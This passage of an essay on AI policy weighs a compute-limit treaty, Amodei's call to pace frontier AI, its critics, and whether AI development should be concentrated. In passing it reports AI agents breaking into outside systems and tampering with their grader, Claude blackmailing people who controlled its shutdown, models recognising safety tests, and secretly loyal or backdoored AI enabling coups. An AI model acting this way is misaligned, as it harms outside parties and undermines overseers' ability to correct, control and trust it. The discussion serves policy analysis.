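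Members of the proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They would monitor smaller runs down to 10^22 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of the time, would have to keep their chips in facilities open to inspection.

Members would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Without such a ban, the limit on computing would weaken every year, because better methods let developers build equally capable systems with less computing power.

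Under a halt, people could keep the AI tools they already have. As 80,000 Hours points out, companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and ChatGPT would work exactly as before. This only partly answers the objection in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that restrictions might deprive people of tools to design a universal vaccine or prevent famine. If those tools need more capable systems, a halt would delay them, and its supporters have to argue that safety is worth the delay.

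The treaty's feasibility is a more serious problem. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and that the United States lacked the technology to verify that China had stopped. But Harris expects an AI accident with a large death toll, after which President Trump would ask President Xi directly for a stop. He and his brother Edouard want the means of enforcement ready by then, which is close to Barnett and Scher's case for an off switch. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

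The best answer to the doubts about verification is that frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal of October 2026 from more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Governments could check this at a small number of factories. David Krueger's idea of ending production of advanced AI chips relies on the same bottleneck. Neither measure would remove the chips already in data centres, so inspectors would still need to find those and monitor their use.

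Rivals may also cheat. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* sets out the common objection that a pause could not last while the United States and China fear falling behind each other. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a government gains nothing by cheating if the result is a machine that kills its own people. But this argument can deter only governments that believe it. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a leader who puts the risk of that outcome at 5 per cent may still be tempted to cheat.

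Inspections matter because they could sustain an agreement between governments that disagree about the danger. Relations between the countries matter too. Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil, both wanted the United States to stop antagonising China if the world was going to need a treaty (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Force would be the last resort, and Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 essay for TIME that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Barnett and Scher's low rating for war therefore makes sense only if such threats almost never have to be carried out.

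Enforcement would also require surveillance. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies reach for emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and may regret it once the fear has passed. Barnett and Scher accept that governments could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, but argue that careful design and shared control between countries can reduce the danger. They still rate the risk of lock-in as medium.

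How intrusive the surveillance would be depends on what inspectors have to watch. Inspecting a few giant data centres would hardly affect ordinary people, but enforcing a ban on research could mean monitoring what scientists work on and publish. If researchers kept finding ways to train dangerous systems on less hardware, inspectors would have to look at ever smaller computers. A successful ban on research would prevent this, but it would restrict scientific freedom. The reply that careful design can limit the intrusion is much more convincing for inspections of hardware than for a ban on research.

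### Whether the argument needs near-certainty

Paul Christiano reached a similar recommendation from a much lower estimate of the risk. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. In lectures published in November 2026, he put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hoped the real figure would be much lower because they would take more care.

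The disaster he described also differed somewhat from the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's title. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he considered the loss of self-determination terrible even if people survived.

In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. He put the risk of takeover during that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He wanted companies to pause algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in the methods for building AI, until they could protect their models' weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence while AI systems were rapidly improving one another, and the companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong.

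This reason for pausing now depends on a premise about theft that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't include. It also affects how long the pause would last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, understood Christiano to want a pause until both security and alignment were ready. Companies might improve their security fairly quickly, but if they also had to wait for alignment, and Barnett and Scher are right about how long that could take, Christiano's pause would be much more like MIRI's halt.

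Irving (2026) thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, though he does not claim that the number is precise. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October 2026 essay for TIME, he explains that it reflects basic disagreements about AI that researchers have not resolved and probably will not resolve until it is too late to change course. He recommends pausing AI development now, without waiting for those disputes to end. His reason is that nobody knows how AI development will turn out, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt because they think they do know.

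In the earlier pause example, a respected pause halves the risk, a broken one raises it by a quarter, and delay does harm equal to 3 per cent of the loss from takeover. Near-certainty of takeover limits how much a broken pause can add to the risk. If the risk without a pause is already 95 per cent, a broken pause can raise it only to 100.

| Risk without a pause | If rivals respect the pause | If rivals break it | Chance of compliance needed |
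|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 25% | 62.5% | 41% |
| 95% | 47.5% | 100% | 15% |

A pause can be worthwhile at all three levels of risk, so the case for one does not depend on near-certainty of catastrophe. But people who are nearly certain can support a pause that will probably fail, because failure would leave them hardly any worse off. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent needs much better reasons to expect rivals to comply.

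That helps to explain a dispute about whether companies should stop alone. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes calls for individual companies and countries to stop regardless of what their rivals do. According to Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks that a global pause probably will not happen, and that survival may then depend on having people who take alignment seriously inside the leading companies. A campaign for them to leave would remove that protection. Mowshowitz answers that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. He is appealing to a moral rule against imposing such a danger, which has force even if a rival would build the system anyway.

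Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a form of unilateral pause that avoids much of Alexander's objection. One frontier company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite others to join. If nobody followed, it would resume training, having lost some time but kept its researchers and its place in the industry. Irving admits that such conditional promises are difficult because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how their rivals were responding, which they rarely do.

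Some people who support a pause are not mainly worried about power-seeking AI. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports one, although he is relatively unworried about extinction. He fears that a handful of companies will hold extremely powerful AI while the public grows feeble and dependent. He would even like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares consider the one humanity most needs to solve.

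Krueger also supports a halt because people could lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no system tries to seize power. He co-wrote a paper on this risk, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Someone could reject most of Carlsmith's argument and still join Krueger's call for a moratorium.

### Whether a halt would ever end

Barnett and Scher would keep a halt in place until researchers could justify confidence that development would not lead to catastrophe, and they call it "not a complete strategy" because it leaves open what comes next. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) objects that a halt would probably never end. It argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment and that a pause would scare investors away. Only the slow improvement of computer chips would then drive progress, and the chance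 to build superintelligence might never return. The essay treats never building it as worse than "even a moderate existential risk".

Grace, by contrast, expects that people would start again. How sure one has to be of this depends on the danger of going ahead now. Let *p* again be the risk if development continues, *r* the chance that development resumes after a halt, and *t* the chance that it then goes well. For someone who cares only about eventually getting a good superintelligence, a halt is the better choice when

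*r* × *t* > 1 − *p*.

Suppose that the time gained makes a good outcome 80 per cent likely once development resumes. If *p* is 95 per cent, the halt is better as long as the chance of resuming is above about 6 per cent. If *p* is 50 per cent, that chance has to be above 62.5 per cent. The inequality leaves out the lives that people would lead during the halt, which count in its favour, especially for anyone who expects to die without it. The fear of an endless halt is a weak objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, but a considerably stronger one to someone who shares Irving's estimate.

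People who put the risk closer to 50 per cent therefore have good reason to care about how a halt would end. The plan for chips that cannot train new models would last about ten years. That makes a permanent halt less likely, but the plan could expire before anyone finds a safe method. Barnett and Scher's condition avoids that danger, but it brings back the worry that whoever enforces a halt could prolong it.

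## Why Anthropic's chief executive rejected a pause and then called for a slowdown

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially was "fundamentally untenable". In September he wrote that AI companies must slow down. By then he thought the danger was closer, but his account of how AI systems might turn against people was much the same, and most of the change in his position came from other beliefs.

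### What Amodei feared in January

In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compared advanced AI to 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would first want to know whether this "country of geniuses" was hostile and could dominate everyone else. Amodei also worried that terrorists or dictators might use such AI, and that it might cause mass unemployment.

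Amodei rejected the strong form of instrumental convergence, the claim that training on many different tasks inevitably teaches powerful AI systems to seek power. He objected that it assumes a system pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers had found instead that models pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them.

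Thorstad also doubts that systems trained on human writing will become ruthless. Amodei was less reassured by this point, because some humanlike characters are dangerous. A model might learn from science fiction that AI systems rebel, or decide that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. It might also have a power-hungry personality. Amodei claimed that models are unpredictable and hard to control, that some of their odd behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that in very capable models it could threaten humanity. He thought this might well not happen, and that the odds of overcoming AI's dangers were good.

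The policies he drew from this were mild. He wanted companies to improve their training methods, learn to see what happens inside their models, and publish the problems they find. He wanted governments to keep advanced chips away from authoritarian countries and to require leading developers to disclose their safety practices, as laws in California and New York already did.

Anthropic's chief executive did not call for a pause or stronger rules, for two reasons. He thought that laws burden people who doubt the danger and might be right, so stronger rules needed stronger evidence. He also expected authoritarian countries to keep going if every company in the democratic countries slowed down. He allowed for a "slight moderation" in speed, because export controls on chips could give democracies a lead that they could use to be more careful.

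By June, Amodei thought the evidence justified binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how far frontier systems could endanger banks and infrastructure through cyberattacks. He proposed regulating the most powerful models like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe releases. He thought stronger measures could wait until AI resembled nuclear material more than aircraft.

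### What changed by September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going further. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Anthropic had described this trend in *When AI builds itself*. Taken far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which a system can design and develop its own successor without human help. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

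His other reason was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside systems. The agents acted as a large group against targets unrelated to their task and also tried to interfere with the system that graded their work.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would fall short of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Amodei added that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

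Both developments were consistent with what he had written in January. He had predicted that AI would speed up its own development, and had written that evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" might justify much stronger action. In September he judged that such evidence had appeared.

In July, before Amodei called for a slowdown, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei later used the letter's phrase for his own plan.

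### What the extra time is for

People had been calling for a pause since 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or cheating. Studying them to learn how to align later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in complicated ways, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if researchers gained even a year or two before models reach critical capabilities and spent it on alignment.

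His case for delay depends mostly on this premise. In the earlier pause example, it concerns *q*, the risk that remains when everyone respects a pause. Amodei thought that in 2023 *q* would have been almost as high as the risk without a pause, so a pause would have achieved little even if everyone had respected it. He now thinks delay would lower *q* a lot. Someone can change their mind about a pause in this way without changing their estimate of the danger from uncontrolled development.

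The premise is less convincing when applied to 2023. Amodei writes that more time would let the public deliberate about AI, and people could have started deliberating without better models. Governments could also have used those years to work out how to verify an international agreement. The premise also doesn't explain what changed after January, because his January essay already described revealing experiments on Claude, Anthropic's model. In one, Claude blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. Extra time would have been useful in January too, but by September he thought much less time was left.

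Researchers could also study today's models during a complete stop. They might eventually need newer models to check that their methods still worked, but not for some time if there is as much to learn from current models as Amodei believes. So that premise supports either kind of delay, and Amodei needs other premises to prefer a slowdown to a pause.

### Why he still rejects a pause

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three premises:

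- Authoritarian states must not build AI first.
- AI has great benefits.
- It is possible to build AI safely.

He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently about safety, "we would stop".

The premise about authoritarian states counts against a pause by democracies alone, but not against one that China also respects. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei had briefly raised a global pause in September and rejected it only because he thought it unlikely. That forecast about other governments could change.

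The benefits matter to Amodei personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, which is a reason to oppose any delay, including the one he proposes. To favour a slowdown over a pause, he has to think that the first year or so of delay is worth the additional deaths but that a longer stop would not be.

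His other two premises hold only if AI can be built safely. If it can't, a democracy would gain nothing by building it first, and the benefits would never arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can build it safely with present methods. Amodei's remark about stopping suggests that he disagrees with them mainly about whether this is true, and much less about values. But it is hard to hold him to the remark, because he didn't say what evidence would change Anthropic's mind. Stopping would also leave the company's rivals free to continue.

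Amodei is confident because he thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that people sometimes imagine building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, but he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

If Amodei is right, the probability of an AI takeover depends on who builds AI and how they build it. As in the pause example, a government has to compare the risk under different policies. Amodei concludes that the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

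But declining to build powerful AI is also a choice, and it may lower the risk most. Even if choices affect the risk, it doesn't follow that any available choice makes it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that one does. Mowshowitz grants that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

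Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be suggesting that the driver slow to about 50 km/h, whereas he thinks the driver needs to stop. Skill is little help to a driver who cannot see the edge, so the disagreement is about how well researchers can tell that a model is becoming dangerous. Amodei's January essay gives Häggström some support, because it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of its safety tests as tests. OpenAI's Astra later did the same.

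Amodei also thinks a careful company can improve others' choices. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". It works best for a company in the lead, and he admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

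### From a voluntary plan to a law

Amodei's September plan had three steps, which companies and governments could partly take in parallel:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
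3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to verification.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to admit evaluators too. In late September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. By then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that their leaders wanted to legislate on AI.

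Amodei's November essay outlined what a law should contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises his five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, as well as before release.
2. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block any that were unsafe.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies.
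4. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
5. Developers would have to meet set safety standards before making their models more capable.

Anthropic has itself postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also try out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for AI research, which Häggström calls wildly inadequate.

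Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while the legal proposal's waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half. Amodei estimated that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so the legal proposal might gain about as much time as he wants, but the voluntary version would gain far less. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

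### What the critics assume

Some critics think the plan is much too weak. David Krueger told The Indian Express that "regulation is not enough" and repeated his call for a moratorium. Like Häggström, he doesn't share Amodei's belief that developers can keep building more powerful systems safely. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objected that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argued that regulators cannot judge models one at a time, because nobody can reliably predict what a model might do later. They warned that companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval.

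David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, thinks the plan goes too far and calls it "regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new major airline into the American market. Sacks argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits, but that these requirements would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. He also disputes METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

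Sacks's argument about costs doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous, so someone who fears power-seeking could accept it. The argument is strongest, though, against a law that covers small models. The testing that Amodei proposed in June would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and anyone who can afford to train one of those can probably afford an audit. But a law that spares small developers may miss part of the risk, because small models can be dangerous too, as VandeHei and Allen point out, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

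The Townhall column also criticized the September essay for ignoring product liability, which would make Anthropic pay for harm its models caused. Amodei addresses this in a passage of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes. He writes that companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the new law, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws.

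Sacks also doubts the danger. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News) reports that he wants to leave safety to the developers. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) describes his related challenge that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that he is partly right. But one company's delay does not slow its competitors, and Amodei argues that a law is needed because voluntary promises cannot bind everyone.

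Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. He told critics that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. A company has good reason to avoid harming its own customers, but less reason to avoid harming outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. In an AI takeover, nearly all of the harm would fall on people other than the developer's customers and shareholders. Zuckerberg's argument therefore also requires that a company's own losses be large and foreseeable enough to make it as careful as everyone else needs it to be.

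Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that China's government dismissed the September proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The plan gives them grounds for this. Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, partly so that they have room to slow down. These measures make the second step of his plan safer for the United States, but they make the third harder, because China has little reason to accept a slowdown that keeps it behind. Someone who expected China to cooperate might give up some of the lead in exchange for a treaty.

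### The interest of a company going public

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published the September essay, and it did so in November, less than two weeks before he published the second essay. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was also winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A slowdown might protect its lead, and warnings about how powerful AI has become may impress investors.

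These interests do not show that Amodei is wrong. Others can check whether AI is speeding up AI research and whether OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. Krueger, who gains nothing from Anthropic's shares, thinks the danger is greater than Amodei does. The proposals would also put Anthropic at some disadvantage. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is a "very substantial" delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

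The chief executive's interests matter more when outsiders can't check his claims, especially the claim that Anthropic can build very powerful AI safely. He has strong financial reasons to believe this, and his case against a pause depends on it.

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of which laws it will support than its motives are. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the November proposals. But he said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, and suggested testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it. That should be possible soon, because Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top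 priorities.

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, supports independent testing for dangerous capabilities but opposes rules that would leave today's leading companies in control of frontier AI. Both could accept everything Amodei says about the risk and still reject a plan that gave companies like his much of the say over how fast AI develops.

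## Whether control of advanced AI should be concentrated or spread out

Karpf and Dorsey object to Amodei's plan because of who would hold power under it, and people could raise the same objection to almost any plan to restrict AI. Power is concentrated when a few people, firms or states gain control that others cannot check. Reducing the number of AI developers tends to concentrate power, but having many developers gives more people the chance to lose control of a system or misuse one. People who all fear an illegitimate seizure of power, whether by AI systems or by humans who use them, can therefore disagree about whether to concentrate control of AI or spread it out.

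### The case for few developers

Nick Bostrom made a general argument for tight control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

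Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have them. If anyone could build a bomb at home, the threat of punishment would not prevent attacks, because a few people in any large population would destroy a city whatever happened to them afterwards.

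Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and some people have destructive motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population.

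Bostrom thinks that general protection would take extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device around the neck, and computers check its video and audio for suspicious behaviour. He does not recommend building this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and calls it only a "pro tanto" reason for surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He also warns that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government. So someone could accept the hypothesis and still oppose concentrating power.

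A note in the same paper contains a simpler argument that applies directly to AI. If several actors can each take a dangerous step alone, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. When *n* developers each have a probability *q* of letting a dangerous system escape, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 5 per cent, the chance of an escape is 5 per cent with one developer, about 23 per cent with five and about 64 per cent with twenty.

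This is a reason to prefer a single project only if that project would be roughly as careful as each of the developers it replaced. One project with a 25 per cent chance of failure would be more dangerous than five with a 5 per cent chance each. The developers' failures may also not be independent, because companies that train their systems in much the same way may all make the same mistake. For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, having fewer developers would barely reduce the risk. If each developer has a 95 per cent chance of failure, for example, one is nearly as dangerous as five.

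Proposals for a single project differ in who would run it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested an American Manhattan Project for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, discusses this proposal and a "CERN for AI", an international consortium named after the European physics laboratory. The idea of a consortium has interested policymakers less. The research group Forethought explored the international version in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), though it does not plan to continue most of that work. An international project would give rival states less reason to fear the result, but they would first have to agree to it.

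### One Western project or several

An earlier Forethought note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), compares how one Western project and several would affect racing, security and power. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

Merging the Western AI projects would stop them from racing one another, but Forethought expects this to help less than it seems, because teams inside one project may still compete, and regulation could slow a race between several companies even without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

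The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down between human-level and superintelligent AI, when Forethought thinks safety work is most valuable. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the American project. Bureaucracy might also slow the project. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

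A single AI project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. It would also be a more tempting target, and spies might start attacking it earlier. Forethought thinks merging projects into one is more likely to keep model weights from terrorists than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive to try.

Forethought is most confident that a merger would concentrate power. The single project would have no Western rivals with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and no commercial need to share its best systems. It would also work closely with one government. Its founders could limit these dangers by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But this sharing would depend on rules that a government could change, whereas competing companies have to offer good products to survive.

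Forethought's best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls the whole question "very unclear". It lists several ways it could be wrong, including about the threat model. The note puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent and accepts that a higher risk of takeover might outweigh the risk from concentrated power.

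Suppose a merger would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but add 4 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 10 per cent should oppose the merger, because it removes 2 points of risk and adds 4, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent should support it, because it removes 10. The benefit and harm balance when the risk of takeover is 20 per cent, or 10 per cent if dictatorship is only half as bad as takeover.

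In this example, greater fear of AI is a reason to support the merger, but, as with a pause, only if the merger would reduce the risk of takeover. Forethought doubts that it would reduce that risk much. If China's response made the race more dangerous, greater fear of AI would be a reason to oppose the merger.

### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) describes the danger from concentrated power in more detail. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI systems could replace these people and obey a single leader. Forethought is most worried about armies, where autonomous weapons might let someone stage a coup without persuading any soldiers. The whole army would not have to be automated, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene.

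AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. A chief executive might replace the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, eventually including the systems the company supplies to the army. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a signal appears, but Forethought says this deception is still basic and easy to discover. Its warning is about much more advanced systems, so the evidence for it is indirect, as is the evidence for AI takeover.

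Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. They could use it to seize power directly, or to hide secret loyalties from auditors with only weaker systems.

A single project would make all this easier. People outside it might not know enough to audit its systems, and no rival's AI could monitor them. If the armed forces bought all their AI from the project, one hidden flaw or loyalty could affect every system they used. Forethought advises governments to avoid merging projects unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, acknowledging that a merger might reduce racing and theft.

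A coup of this kind is a different threat from power-seeking AI, because a coup leader needs AI systems that obey, while the danger in Carlsmith's argument is that they will not do what people want. Better alignment could therefore make coups easier. A leader might also seize power with AI systems that only appear loyal and later lose it to them. Audits for hidden goals would help against both dangers. It is harder to decide how many developers there should be, because merging them might make an AI takeover less likely but a coup more likely.

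Forethought does not conclude that everyone should have every capability. It would decide separately for each one:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | At first only those who protect critical systems |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategic advice | The public, in most cases |

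### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo, who researched this subject at OpenAI, thinks people should stop dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), he argues that the distinction will matter less as AI systems become agents. A person who wants to misuse an agent will give it a goal to pursue by itself, and it may then behave much like an agent that chose the goal on its own. Similar technical work would help in both cases. For example, detecting an AI system that is waiting for a chance to deceive its developers is much like detecting one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger.

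Ngo proposes the idea of a misaligned coalition, a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. It could be a terrorist group, a law-breaking corporation or part of a government. Outsiders may not know whether its humans or its AI systems are in charge, but he thinks they usually don't need to know that to stop it.

The size of the coalition matters much more for policy. Ngo's example is biological weapons. People who fear that terrorists will build them usually oppose open weights, because publishing a model would give terrorists an expert assistant. But Ngo points out that armies have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. A state that wants such weapons will have advanced AI even if no one publishes it, while open models might help its potential victims defend themselves. Someone who fears states could therefore support open weights.

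Ngo's example is compatible with the view that policy follows closely from the threat model, because he changes both. An attack by terrorists and an attack by an army belong to different threat models, even if they use the same virus, because the actors differ. Many different actors could likewise bring about an "illegitimate seizure of power", so it covers more than one threat model.

Identifying the actor that poses the threat doesn't settle whether control should be concentrated or spread out. Against a hostile state, open models help only if defenders have the laboratories and time to use them to develop vaccines, and only if this benefit exceeds the help that terrorists get from the same models. If the threat is a misaligned AI system inside a leading company, one person might want a single, heavily guarded project to contain such systems, while another might want rival companies that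 could expose them. Their disagreement is partly about the threat, such as whether the rivals' AI systems would join in the deception, and partly about other matters, such as whether a government would run the project competently.

Ngo suspects that the two fears divide American politics by party, and he does not want AI safety to split the same way. His broader category could help prevent this by drawing each side's attention to the coalitions it tends to ignore. But a government would still need another way to decide what to do when measures against small coalitions strengthen large ones.

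### Publishing the weights

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that campaigns about AI doom would themselves lead to a catastrophe in which a few companies controlled AI. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so he thinks those companies could gain enormous influence over what people believe. Open models would let others build their own assistants.

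LeCun also rejects the power-seeking threat model, because he thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. His support for open models is therefore little guide to what someone who accepts the threat model should do. Such a person could still share his fear of the companies but would have to weigh it against the danger from the models themselves.

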